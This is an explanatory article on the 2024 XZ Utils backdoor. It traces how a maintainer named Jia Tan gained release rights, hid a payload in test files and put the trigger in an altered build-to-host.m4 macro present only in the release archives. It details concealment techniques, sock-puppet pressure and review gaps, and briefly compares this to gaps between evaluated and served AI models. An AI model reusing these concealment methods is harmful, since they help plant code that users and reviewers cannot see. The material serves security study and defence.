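# The XZ Utils backdoor and the release archives that did not match the public repository

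## What XZ Utils is and how its source code reaches users

XZ Utils is free data-compression software included in almost every Linux system. Two of its releases in early 2024, version 5.6.0 of 24 February and version 5.6.1 of 9 March, contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it while investigating odd behaviour on his Debian machines and disclosed it on 29 March. The software company Red Hat gave it the number CVE-2024-3094 in the public register of security flaws. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data in the project's repository, the public store of source code where anyone can review each change. Freund's disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), located the line that activated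 it "solely in the distributed tarballs", so someone who read every build file in the repository would not have seen it. Tarballs are release archives, the packed source files that a project publishes for each numbered version. Linux distributions, operating systems such as Debian and Fedora that build packages and ship them to users, worked from those archives.

The package has two main parts. The command-line program xz shrinks files and restores them, and the library liblzma lets other programs do the same by loading its code. Lasse Collin, with help from others, designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), its compression method produces files about 70% the size of those made by the older gzip program. The format spread to source archives, Linux kernel images and the packages of several distributions. Collin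 maintained XZ Utils as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". By 2024 he shared the work with a second maintainer (a person with the right to accept changes and publish releases), who used the name Jia Tan and made the two releases that contained the backdoor.

### Why a login server loads a compression library

SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to a Linux machine remotely. The server program, sshd, which comes from the OpenSSH project, listens for connections and decides who can log in. Code that runs inside sshd before that decision is therefore in a nearly ideal position for an attack.

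OpenSSH has no use for liblzma. The connection runs through systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. A service can notify systemd that it has finished starting, and systemd can then start whatever was waiting for it. OpenSSH did not send that notification, so Debian, Fedora and some other distributions patched sshd to send it by way of a library called libsystemd. And libsystemd, for other purposes, depended on liblzma. The chain was therefore:

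sshd → libsystemd → liblzma

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes the two ways programs get their libraries. Static linking copies the library into the finished program. Dynamic linking leaves only a reference, and when the program starts, a loader finds the library on the machine and brings it into memory, along with every library it depends on in turn. The patched sshd used dynamic linking, so its indirect link to liblzma was enough to bring the library into its memory, whether or not sshd compressed anything. The library's code then ran in the same process as the login check, with the same privileges.

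sshd's dependency on liblzma was not a fault in OpenSSH, and it was largely unnecessary. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not patch sshd in this way, so their login servers did not load liblzma by this route. The notification is simple enough that the OpenSSH developers wrote their own version without libsystemd after the incident. On 29 February 2024, a contributor proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, between the two backdoored releases. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack, but it had not yet reached a systemd release when XZ Utils 5.6.0 came out.

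### From a commit to an installed package

XZ's developers keep their source code in Git, which records each change as a "commit" with its author, its date and the exact lines altered. When a version is ready, a maintainer names that state of the files by attaching a tag, such as v5.6.0, to one commit. Anyone can review everything up to this point line by line.

The tagged files alone are not quite enough to build the program. The build of a C package has to be adapted to the compiler, processor and optional features available on the machine that compiles it. XZ uses Autoconf for this, a tool that Cox describes in a companion post, *The xz attack shell script* (2024). Autoconf reads a short file called configure.ac, brings in macro files (reusable fragments of script, with names ending in .m4), and generates a long program called the configure script. The configure script inspects the machine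 it runs on and writes the Makefiles, which contain the instructions for compiling.

A tool generates a script from macro files, and running that script produces the instructions for building the program. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) calls this "build code generation". Hardly anyone reads the generated script or instructions, because they are long and machine-written, and they look much the same from one project to the next.

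By custom, the configure script and its supporting macro files go into the release archive but not the repository, and XZ followed this custom. The maintainer runs the tools on a personal computer at release time, and the tools copy macro files from that computer into the archive. It was therefore normal for a macro file to appear only in the archive. Even people who know these tools well can lose track of where the files are kept. Allbery (2024), in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor*, first assumed that the legitimate version of the macro file at issue was in XZ's repository, then agreed with a correspondent that it had never been there.

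The XZ Utils release archives did not have to differ from the public repository. In an April 2024 mailing-list exchange, one participant pointed out that "make dist", the packaging command in Autoconf's tool family, adds many files that the repository lacks, whereas newer build systems package a plain snapshot of the repository. Eigler (2024) replied that not every project using the older tools runs "make dist" either. He argued that these projects can also release a plain snapshot if their developers are willing to keep the generated scripts in the repository.

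After packing the archive, the maintainer signs and uploads it. XZ's releases went to a page on GitHub, the commercial site that then hosted the repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) counts four source archives that Jia Tan uploaded for version 5.6.0, each with a signature file.

A packager at each distribution then writes or updates a recipe, which gives the address of the source archive, the commands for building it and, commonly, a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The NixOS recipe for XZ 5.6.0, which Malka reproduces, consists of little more than the address of the uploaded archive and its hash. The distribution's build machine downloads the archive, checks the hash, runs the configure script, compiles the program and packages the result. As a precaution, some distributions discard the configure script they received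 and run Autoconf again to make a fresh one, as Debian does for part of its packages. But Debian runs Autoconf on the macro files in the archive, so the build still uses a bad macro file if the archive contains one.

Users see none of these steps and simply accept an update. A new release can move through them quickly. Debian added 5.6.0 to its "unstable" branch two days after the release and to "testing", the next stage on the way to a stable version, on 5 March. When Freund wrote his disclosure, few distributions had adopted the backdoored versions, and most of those had done so only in pre-release systems.

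### Two archives under one version number

Anyone who opened the GitHub page for XZ 5.6.0 found two sorts of source archive side by side.

GitHub creates one kind of release archive itself and labels it "source code". GitHub's *downloading source code archives* explains that the site generates this archive on request, keeps it for a while and then deletes it. It contains the repository's files as they stood at the tag, and the maintainer doesn't package it. The maintainer creates and uploads the other kind, which should contain the tagged files plus the generated ones, but nothing enforces this. Freund noticed that the altered line was in the uploaded archives but not in the "source code" downloads, which were on the same page.

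It seems odd, in hindsight, that distributions preferred the upload. They had reasons, and Malka lists several.

The most practical reason to build from the uploaded archive is that it requires fewer tools. It includes a ready-made configure script, so a machine needs a shell and a compiler but not Autoconf. This is a convenience for most distributions, but it was a necessity for NixOS. NixOS packagers usually take GitHub's generated archives, so Malka, a NixOS developer, was surprised to find that the bad XZ had reached NixOS users. The reason was the bootstrap, the sequence in which a distribution builds its basic tools out of almost nothing. XZ comes very early in that sequence because the source archives of other basic packages are .xz files, which the builder must be able to unpack. Building XZ from the repository requires Autoconf, which depends on XZ. The configure script in the uploaded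 archive removes this circular dependency.

Another reason is that an uploaded archive is a fixed snapshot. Developers can alter a repository later, but packagers can check a single file against a known hash. The archives GitHub generates are less reliable for this purpose, because a change in the compression software can produce slightly different bytes from the same source files. The hash in every recipe then fails to match, even though the source hasn't changed. After an incident exposed this problem, GitHub admitted in *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) that it had not always been clear about it, and promised to keep the downloads identical byte for byte for at least a year from 21 February 2023. A packager who wants a recipe to work in five years could reasonably consider that too short.

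Distributions also use release archives out of habit. The earliest Linux distributions worked from source archives years before Git existed, and the practice never obviously needed fixing. Saving space through compression, which Malka also mentions, can't have been a major reason, because GitHub compresses its own archives too. Some maintainers think the practice is right. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards the difference between archive and repository as a feature, since it lets him include manual pages and configure scripts that users would otherwise have to generate.

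Malka thinks these reasons do not justify the risk and that distributions should build from the repository wherever they can. Changes made by two projects suggest that many can. Arch Linux switched XZ to a build from Git on 28 March 2024, the day before the public disclosure, and the operating system Haiku moved to GitHub's snapshots two days later. Both had used the uploaded archive by preference and could quickly stop using it. NixOS could not make the same change at that point in its bootstrap.

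Jia Tan could commit changes to the repository as well as publish archives, so building from the repository would not have kept a hostile maintainer out. But Jia Tan would then have had to commit the activating instruction there, as a dated and named change that other people might read.

### What a signature proves

XZ's uploaded archives came with digital signatures, but these did not protect users from the backdoor. To sign a file, a maintainer uses a private key, which nobody else should have, to compute a short piece of data from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since. This protects well against a stranger who breaks into a download server and replaces the archive.

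A signature does not protect users against a malicious signer. On the project's page about the incident, *xz backdoor*, Collin writes under his online name that Jia Tan created and signed the archives of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and that any archive Collin signed was his own work (Larhzu, 2024). A distribution that checked the signature on 5.6.0 would have got a valid result, because the file did come, unaltered, from a person with the right to publish it. Someone quoted by the security company Duo made the same point, describing the attacker as "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish this".

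The signature covers only the bytes of the archive, not where they came from. Everyone was relying on the archive being the tagged commit plus the unmodified output of Autoconf, which the signature does not verify. The hash in a distribution's recipe has the same limit. NixOS's recipe, for example, contained the correct hash of the malicious file.

The signatures later let Collin tell which releases came from Jia Tan, because each maintainer had signed only his own archives.

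### The same question about an AI model

A similar gap can exist between an AI model that outsiders have tested and the one that the public uses. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, and developers save copies of these weights during training, called checkpoints. The evaluated checkpoint is the one that the developer or outside testers tested for safety. The served model, which answers users' requests, consists of some set of weights together with the prompts, filters and settings that the developer has added.

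Reviewers of XZ could read the repository while distributions built from the release archive. People who rely on reviews of AI models are in a similar position, because evaluators can test a checkpoint while users talk to the served model. In both cases, somebody has to establish whether users receive what reviewers examined. The XZ case is not evidence that any AI developer has served something other than what evaluators examined.

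## How one contributor gained the right to make and sign releases

Jia Tan got the right to publish XZ releases from Collin, who granted it in stages between 2022 and early 2024. Jia Tan began with small patches, or proposed changes. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, someone using the name sent the first to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, adding a settings file for text editors. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which give identical output every time. Collin merged the first commit by Jia Tan on 7 February 2022. Cox finds nothing wrong with these early contributions, even in retrospect.

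### Pressure on the only maintainer

In April 2022 Jia Tan sent another harmless patch. Three days later someone using the name Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin had not accepted it, although Collin had by then accepted four others. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow. He said that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan, who had been helping him off the mailing list, might take a bigger role.

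The emails then got harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June. Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it and suggested handing XZ to someone else. Kumar asked Jia Tan on the list, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

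Kumar and Ens were probably invented. According to Cox, the journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data leaked from hacked companies. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), a software-engineering study of the attack, also treats them as puppet accounts, but it found no direct links between Jia Tan and the various other accounts that helped the attack along. The case that Kumar and Ens were invented rests on the lack of any other trace of them and on how well their emails served Jia Tan.

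The effect of the pressure is harder to judge. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the emails and in answer to a fairly mild question, so he may already have been inclined to offer one. However, Sam James, a Gentoo developer who had known the project for years, says Collin agreed to Jia Tan becoming release manager but "felt pressured into it" (James (2024), in *Last rites*).

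### From commit rights to a signed archive

Jia Tan gained practical powers over the project during the next year and a half. On 30 November 2022, Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both him and Jia Tan. On 30 December, Jia Tan merged a batch of commits straight into the repository, which is the first proof that Jia Tan had commit rights. In March 2023, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs malformed input, so that it sent its reports on XZ to Jia Tan.

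Sources differ on how the project's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its repositories, was created. Cox writes that Jia Tan joined it on 28 October 2022. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created it and the XZ repository on 12 December 2022, and so owned both. These claims can't both be right, because Jia Tan would have joined the organisation six weeks before it existed. Collin's public statements don't resolve the conflict.

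They also disagree about Jia Tan's first release. Przymus and Durieux put it on 13 December 2022 and Cox on 18 March 2023. The release records count against December. Versions 5.4.0 and 5.2.10 came out on the 13th, and the XZ Utils (2022) announcement ends with Collin's name. The timestamp on Jia Tan's signing key, in a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2024), converts to 28 December, two weeks too late. (A key's owner can renew that stamp, so this is only supporting evidence.)

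Jia Tan and Collin shared the work on the next release, 5.4.1 of 11 January 2023. Jia Tan wrote the release notes, according to *ChangeLog*, the FreeBSD operating system's copy of XZ's change history. Collin signed the archive about an hour and a quarter later. The time of his signature is in an error log that a Gentoo user posted because Collin's key had since expired (Hopkins (2023), in *app-arch/xz-utils-5.4.1 with USE=verify-sig*).

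Jia Tan signed a release tag in the repository in March 2023 but did not make a release archive until later. Cox writes that Jia Tan "tags and builds" version 5.4.2, but Collin's later review notes on Tukaani, the website of the group of projects that includes XZ, are more exact. According to those notes, Jia Tan signed the tags for 5.4.2 and 5.2.11, and Collin made and signed both archives. The first archives Jia Tan made were for 5.2.12 and 5.4.3. Release notes reproduced by Dubbs in *xz-5.4.3* date version 5.4.3 to 4 May 2023.

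The distributions' actions fit this date. Persson notes in a mailing-list post that Fedora added Jia Tan's public key on 4 May. Gentoo added it on 5 May, and its recipe fetched the key from Collin's website (James (2023), in *sec-keys/openpgp-keys-jiatan*). Collin had also signed the key, which is the usual way to vouch that a key belongs to its owner. James concludes that no check on the chain of trust would have helped, and he is almost certainly right, because the chain was genuine.

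The last step came on 19 January 2024, when Jia Tan moved XZ's website to GitHub's web hosting service. A week later, Jia Tan announced version 5.4.6 and told users that the downloads were at the new address and that the old links would redirect there (XZ Utils (2024)). The first backdoored release came 29 days later.

### Who controlled what

Collin's statement about the incident, also on Tukaani, divides access by where things were hosted. Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub. Together with the dates above, that gives the following picture for February 2024:

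| Part of the project | Collin | Jia Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Main Tukaani website | yes | no |
| Tukaani's own Git server | yes | no |
| XZ repository on GitHub | yes | yes |
| XZ web pages | controlled the domain name | could edit the pages, on GitHub |
| Address for bug reports | yes | yes |
| Key for signing releases | his own | their own |

After the disclosure, Collin could take back the web pages by deleting one domain record. Before then, the division of control had protected very little, because the project's official repository and then its downloads had moved to GitHub, so Jia Tan never needed the main site.

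When the news broke, Persson worried that the attacker could also upload files to the main site, because the older archives there were apparently signed with the same key as the ones on GitHub. Collin's statement rules that out. It also implies that Collin uploaded those older archives himself, so until the move, a second person handled Jia Tan's files before they reached some users. Persson's post quotes another Fedora developer as saying that Fedora had switched its download source to GitHub about two months earlier.

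Collin also checked the archives. He noticed that one of the 5.4.4 archives was too big and had Jia Tan compress it again. In 5.4.5, he saw that the packed files had the wrong ownership and permissions. The most likely cause was that Jia Tan had run the standard packing command instead of XZ's own variant. Collin writes that Jia Tan would not admit to such a simple mistake, even though admitting it would have been the easiest way to stop his questions. Collin then built the archive himself and compared the two with a command that lists every difference in their files. He found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead.

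Collin had compared the 5.4.5 archives because something looked odd. The same comparison on 5.6.0 would probably have listed the altered macro file, because Collin's own build would have contained the ordinary one, but there is no sign that anyone made that comparison before the release. The release process did not require a second person to rebuild an archive before users got it. In February 2024 one person could therefore write a change, build an archive with content that was not in the repository, and give it a valid signature.

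Jia Tan had used this power honestly for almost ten months. Collin later checked all the archives Jia Tan had made for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 and found no malicious content. Nobody knew this on the evening of 29 March 2024, when James was considering, in a Gentoo (2024) bug thread, going back to the last release that Collin had signed.

### What the project's history shows

Przymus and Durieux tried to reconstruct how Jia Tan worked from the whole public record instead of selected examples. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and looked up 62 email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked accounts. They labelled the emails, code reviews and discussions by hand, developing categories as they went because no scheme existed for this sort of attack. A program sorted 91,263 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations.

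Most of Jia Tan's work, measured in lines, was documentation and translation. Jia Tan focused on code in 2022 and on maintenance in 2023, taking over release announcements, users' questions and the build system from Collin one after another. Only eight commits were malicious, all in 2024. Przymus and Durieux think the dull work was meant to build credibility without attracting much scrutiny. They may be right, but they also concede that an enthusiastic honest contributor would leave much the same record. That seems to me the more important finding for anyone hoping to identify the next such attacker from their commit history.

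The public record is incomplete and in places misleading. The study draws on no private conversations and only part of the project's chat history. For example, it raises the suspicion that Jia Tan replaced the translators' work with machine translations or text copied from other projects, but Collin reviewed the translation files and found them in order. They differed from the translators' versions in things like spacing fixes, most of which the project had discussed with the translators. The study is also inconsistent about commit rights. It states that Jia Tan does not appear to have exploited them in the attack, but the eight malicious commits were made using those rights.

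Collin and Jia Tan sometimes committed work in each other's names by agreement, which affects any statistic based on commit authorship. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, found that Jia Tan changed 132 lines per file on average, against 47 for Collin, and they call the difference anomalous. Translation work is a more ordinary possible explanation, since a single update to the Spanish translation could change more than 300 lines.

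### Who was behind the name

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) still described the identity as unknown in July 2026. The evidence is a name, some email addresses, the writing, and Git's record of each commit.

Freund thought it unlikely that somebody had hacked an honest developer's computer, because Jia Tan had spent weeks publicly discussing supposed fixes for problems that the backdoor caused. Jia Tan also vanished once the backdoor was discovered, according to the XZ Utils list of authors, though a hacking victim would have had good reason to come forward.

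The most detailed theory about Jia Tan's identity drew on the time zone that Git stores with each commit. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits by Jia Tan in the zone eight hours ahead of UTC, which includes China, and 14 in zones two or three hours ahead. He guessed that Jia Tan lived in China and worked for Israel, and that the 14 commits marked visits or joint work. Hess (2024) replied in the same thread that Collin had applied many of the outlying commits, so they would show Collin's time zone.

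Collin's notes support Hess's explanation for the two large commits from 12 February 2024, which Colomar found most suspicious. Collin had asked for that work, edited it slightly and, as agreed, committed it under Jia Tan's name. Hess's explanation doesn't cover four other commits from the following weeks, which list Jia Tan as the committer. A Git option that copies the author's date could explain those, but Collin doesn't know whether Jia Tan used it. In any case, the time zone comes from the settings on the committer's computer, so an impostor can set it to anything.

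More than one person may have been behind the name Jia Tan. The list of authors refers to Jia Tan and "the team behind him", without giving evidence for a team. Welsh and colleagues grouped Jia Tan's GitHub issues by features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone, and found that the issues separated best into two groups. They take this as a hint of two writers, but it is weak evidence because one person's style also shifts with subject and mood, and the researchers don't report the same test on anyone known to have written alone.

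People suspect a state was behind the attack mostly because it took so long. *XZ Utilsバックドア* (2024), by the research team at the security company Akamai, argues that operations this long are usually run by state-backed groups, but adds that nobody knew which state it might be. This inference is based on such groups' past behavior, and no technical evidence made public so far ties Jia Tan to a government. Collin, who dealt with Jia Tan privately for about two years, has been writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, and says it is taking much longer than he expected.

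## What was in the repository and what was only in the release archives

The backdoor relied on Jia Tan's ability both to change XZ's repository and to publish its release archives. The payload, a compiled object file and the scripts for installing it, was in the repository, where Freund found it among the test data. The trigger, a short build instruction that unpacked the payload, was only in the archives.

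| In the repository, and so in the archives too | Only in the release archives |
|---|---|
| bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, a test file containing the first hidden script | build-to-host.m4, a macro file with the trigger added |
| good-large_compressed.lzma, a test file containing a longer script and the object file | The configure script that Autoconf generated from that macro file |
| Code in liblzma that uses indirect functions | |
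| An ignore-list entry for build-to-host.m4 | |
| A stray full stop that disabled the check for the Landlock sandbox | |

Neither part of the backdoor did anything without the other. On his Tukaani page about the incident, Collin calls the test files "harmless without the trigger code". The trigger code first searched the source files for a certain marker. Without the test files, it found none and set its own command to an empty string.

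Not everything in the left-hand column was malicious. An honest developer could have committed the indirect-function code and the ignore-list entry, and the full stop was not part of the SSH backdoor.

### The commits

When Collin cleaned up the source code, he reverted eight of Jia Tan's commits. FreeBSD's copy of the change history lists them.

Three of the eight commits came before version 5.6.0. Two of these dealt with a pair of test files for RISC-V, a family of processors. The third, made on 23 February with the message "Tests: Add a few test files", added five files, including the two in the table. Going by the commit dates, Jia Tan wrote the 5.6.0 release notes less than 17 hours later.

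The other five commits date from a single hour on 9 March. One replaced the two files that hid the payload, one replaced the RISC-V files, and one added a test. The remaining two changed liblzma's checksum code, in one case to silence an error report that the backdoor was causing. Jia Tan added the release notes for 5.6.1 a little over an hour after the last of these commits. Nobody outside the project had a realistic chance to review them before the release.

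It isn't clear what the RISC-V files were for. Collin describes the commit that added them as the first preparation for the backdoor. He thinks a remark he had made about their dictionary size (a compression setting) gave Jia Tan an excuse to update something hidden in them. But the scripts that Cox analyzes in *The xz attack shell script* read only the other two files. The RISC-V files did contain real test data, though Collin says it would have fitted into much smaller files.

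Reverting a commit removes its changes from the current source but leaves them in the history. The developers discussed removing the eight commits from the history as well. Collin thought the main benefit would be that antivirus programs would stop complaining about the files. The project decided against it, so anyone can still fetch the payload from XZ's past versions. In his message for the cleanup commit, Collin wrote that the payloads violated Debian's free-software guidelines, that the maintainer who added them had disappeared, and that "Backdoors are bad for security."

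Collin also reviewed the rest of Jia Tan's work from December 2022 to March 2024, commit by commit. He published the finished notes on Tukaani on 29 May 2024, the same day as the first clean releases. He left out trivial commits and GitHub settings files, and checked the translations separately. He usually marked commits "OK". Many of the faults he lists are mistakes any contributor might make, such as a memory leak in a test, a copying error in the code that detects one compiler, and a fix for a rare case that caused another bug, which went unnoticed for months.

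Some commits that look alarming have ordinary explanations. In late 2023 Jia Tan disabled a memory-error detector for several functions, as someone hiding a flaw might do. Collin had done the same thing first, because the code deliberately reads up to 15 bytes beyond a buffer and ignores them. Three days before the disclosure, Jia Tan shortened the project's instructions for reporting security flaws, which later led to a lot of speculation. Collin had already asked for simpler GitHub templates, and shortening this document seemed reasonable to him too.

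Collin had approved much of this work, so he is not an independent reviewer. But he worked more closely with Jia Tan than anyone else. He names the commits, and for some of the long and tedious ones he gives the commands he used so readers can repeat the check.

The indirect-function code dates from June 2023. An indirect function lets a library include several versions of the same routine and choose one when a program starts. XZ used this to select a faster checksum routine on processors that support it, and the backdoor later ran its own code during that selection. The feature was a reasonable speed improvement, and Collin wrote some of the commits for it, which Jia Tan merged. Collin has since removed the feature.

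The backdoor's hidden scripts look for a source file called crc_x86_clmul.h, which got that name on 11 January 2024, when Collin reorganised the checksum code. Cox guesses that an earlier draft of the scripts looked for the old name and that Collin broke it by accident. If he is right, work on the backdoor began before that date. Collin's notes mention that Jia Tan disliked the reorganisation at first but accepted it in January. This fits Cox's guess, although developers often object to each other's reorganisations.

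### The stray full stop

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access it doesn't need, so an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. The xz command uses it where available. XZ can be built with CMake as well as Autoconf, and each build system has to check whether the build machine supports Landlock.

On 26 February Jia Tan changed how CMake decides whether to enable the sandbox. The old check only looked for a particular header file. The new one compiles a small program and enables the sandbox if the compilation succeeds. Jia Tan's reason was sound, since some systems have the header file but not the system calls that go with it. However, one line of the program contained only a full stop, which is not valid C, so the compilation failed on every machine. CMake then left the sandbox out without a warning unless the person building XZ had explicitly required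 it.

Commenters on GitHub found this fault within hours of Freund's disclosure, and sjw (2024), a participant on the same mailing list, passed it on. The fault had little practical effect because it was only in version 5.6.1, and sjw knew of no distribution that built XZ with CMake. It also couldn't have helped the backdoor, because CMake doesn't run the configure script that contained the trigger.

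Collin calls the added full stop sabotage. A typo would look the same, but Jia Tan's other commits from those weeks make an accident hard to believe. Collin seems to have checked for repeats, because he notes that a spacing change from November 2023 has "no dots". The full stop is the only item in the table that did harm without the trigger, and it was publicly visible in plain text.

### Why the test files looked normal

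A program that decodes compressed files has to cope with damaged ones, so its developers test it on deliberately broken files. XZ had a directory of these long before Jia Tan arrived. According to its README, people had made many of them by hand with a hex editor, and "there is no better “source code” than the files themselves". An unexplained object file would have raised questions elsewhere in the repository, but developers expected to find strange binary files in this directory.

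Binary files are hard to review in Git because the log shows only their size, whereas for a text file it shows the exact lines that changed. The commit of 23 February lists one file that grew from 0 to 484 bytes and another that grew from 0 to 35,430. Jonathan Schleifer extracted the hidden object file and measured it at 88 KB, according to a message that Fernhout (2024) quotes on the same list. It fit inside the larger test file because it was compressed.

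Jia Tan also documented the files. The README accurately says that bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz contains three compressed streams, and that the first and last are valid but the middle one has corrupt data. A careful reviewer who tested the file would have found that it matched this description. Jia Tan had corrupted the middle stream by swapping certain byte values, and swapping them back produced a script. The other file, good-large_compressed.lzma, was a valid compressed file, as its name suggests, and decompressed to scrambled data with blocks of filler in between.

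Freund thought there had been one sign that the files were suspicious, since no test in 5.6.0 used them. This clue is weaker than it sounds because, according to Collin's notes, XZ's test script automatically runs a decompression test on any file in the directory whose name matches certain patterns. Freund may have meant that no test mentioned the files by name. On 9 March, Jia Tan supplied a test that named bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, ten minutes before replacing the file.

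The explanation for that replacement was the weakest part of the disguise. Jia Tan wrote that the original files came from random data on a personal machine, and that new ones made from a constant seed (a fixed starting number) would be easier to reproduce. But the commit changed only the two binary files, and nobody could reproduce them without the program that had generated them. A reviewer could have asked for that program without suspecting a backdoor. Collin now says that any replacement for the RISC-V files should come with a generator.

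Fernhout listed all the test files that Jia Tan had uploaded and found seven. Collin's cleanup removed the same seven.

### The altered macro file

Projects that use Autoconf copy many of their macro files from Gnulib, a library of shared code maintained by the GNU project. One of these files, the ordinary build-to-host.m4, converts directory names from the form used on the build machine to the form used on the machine where the program will run.

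The comparison sjw posted between Gnulib's version and the one in XZ's archives shows one changed line and 27 new ones. The changed line, the first in the file, contains the serial number that identifies the macro's version, which went from 3 to 30. The jump would surprise only someone who knew that Gnulib's current version was 3.

Jia Tan may not have edited the file's copyright line. Cox's comparison shows it changing from 2023 to 2023–2024, and he takes this as an attempt to make the file look current, but he compared the file with an older original. The Gnulib version that sjw used already has the later year, so Jia Tan may have started from a newer copy.

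The new lines look much like the old ones, with comments and variable names that begin with the same letters. One comment describes a search for macros defined by Automake, a companion tool to Autoconf, "in the order listed in the Automake 1.10a+ documentation". But the line beneath it searches the source files for four hash signs, five letters or digits and four more hash signs at the end of a line, a pattern that matched only bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz. Another comment, four lines long, describes how the new code avoids duplicating the "host conversion code", which sounds like something this file would need to do.

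Cox calls the result "a fairly plausible set of diffs, in case anyone thought to check". That seems right for someone skimming the file, but a closer reader could have noticed a few oddities. A variable with "prefix" in its name holds the ending of a file name. Another records whether the search succeeded, but sjw found nothing that used it. Above all, the last command in the new code feeds text to a shell and discards any error messages, which a macro for converting directory names has no obvious reason to do.

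On 15 February, nine days before 5.6.0, Jia Tan added build-to-host.m4 to the repository's ignore list. Git reports any file in a developer's working folder that isn't part of the repository, except those named on this list. Collin judges the entry correct, because XZ's setup script creates build-to-host.m4 and several other macro files each time a developer runs it, and none of them belongs in the repository. After the disclosure, though, the commit looked like an attempt to hide the altered file, and the entry would also have kept Git from reporting an altered copy on a maintainer's machine.

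The trigger was also in the configure script generated from this file, where it was even less conspicuous.

### What a reviewer could have seen

Someone who read every commit would have seen only what is in the left-hand column of the table. They could have found the full stop, in a commit that added 54 lines to five files, or asked where the test data came from, but nothing in the repository unpacked the payload.

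The release archive contained the whole backdoor. For 5.6.0, people could read the archive's contents without unpacking it, because Debian had imported them into its own public repository. Freund's disclosure links to the altered line on Debian's website. Debian shipped 5.6.0 on 26 February, so that line was probably readable in a web browser for about a month before anyone pointed it out.

Release archives are hard to read because they are so large. Biscuolo (2024), writing to the developers of the Guix distribution a few days after the disclosure, quotes a proposal to remove generated files from the archives of the programming language PHP. According to the proposal, extra files in an archive would normally arouse suspicion, but everyone expects configure scripts that have "hundreds of thousands of lines" and aren't in the repository. Biscuolo wondered whether scripts that long were the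 norm.

A reviewer who compared the archive with the repository would have found many differences, nearly all of them harmless. Collin's notes on Jia Tan's earlier, legitimate archives list some that are normal for XZ. The packing process updates the translation files and compiles them into a binary form, generates a log of changes, and includes PDF documents whose timestamps differ each time. The configure script and the macro files add further differences.

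In a list like this, build-to-host.m4 would have appeared as one more macro file with no counterpart in the repository. To see that somebody had altered it, the reviewer needed to compare it with the Gnulib original or with a fresh copy made by running XZ's setup script on the tagged source. Either comparison would have shown the 28 lines immediately.

### Stenberg's description of the method in 2021

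Three years before the XZ attack, Daniel Stenberg described how someone could bypass a project's repository in this way. On 28 March 2021, an outsider put an obvious backdoor into PHP's repository under the names of two regular developers, and people quickly spotted it. Two days later, Stenberg published *HOWTO backdoor curl* (2021), in which he considered how he would attack his own project.

He thought that getting hostile code into curl's repository and keeping it there would be very hard, because other developers would review it and about a hundred automated jobs would test it. An attacker using what he called "the skip-git-altogether methods" would put the code straight into a release archive, avoiding the reviews and tests, and the code would never show up in Git. To find it, somebody would have to compare the release with the repository, "which usually isn't done by anyone that I know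 of".

Stenberg considered how an intruder might tamper with curl's release archives. He made them on his own machine, so the attacker would have to break into it or alter his release scripts, which he thought would be awfully hard. The attacker might instead replace an archive on the download server, but users who checked the signature would notice. Jia Tan faced neither obstacle, as a maintainer who made and signed the XZ Utils archives. Biscuolo points out that Stenberg's account of this method omits the possibility of persuading a project to accept a new maintainer who can publish releases. Stenberg does discuss tricking or threatening existing developers elsewhere in the post, but only as a way to get code into the repository.

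Jia Tan's attack was also more careful than the one Stenberg imagined, in which the hostile code goes into the archive. An unfamiliar 35 KB binary file found only in XZ's archives would have been easier to notice than 28 altered lines in a file that belonged there. This is probably why Jia Tan risked committing the payload to a public repository, where test data attracted little attention.

Biscuolo classes the attack as a combination of two of Stenberg's methods, skipping Git and attacking "further down the chain", because the real target was sshd. This stretches Stenberg's meaning a little, since he used "the chain" to mean the people who handle curl between its release and its users. When readers of the post suggested attacking the libraries that curl depends on, he replied that those were separate projects and that he could not keep them safe. XZ was likewise a separate project that OpenSSH's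 developers could not keep safe, but unlike curl's developers, they had not chosen the dependency.

After the XZ disclosure, Stenberg wrote that he had been making curl releases "the #xz way" since the 1990s, and conceded that this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the generated files are fine. Someone suggested that he build the archives through a public, automated process on another machine. He didn't rule it out, but said that many people would now ask him to do it and none would help with the work or pay for it.

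## How the altered build file put the backdoor into the library

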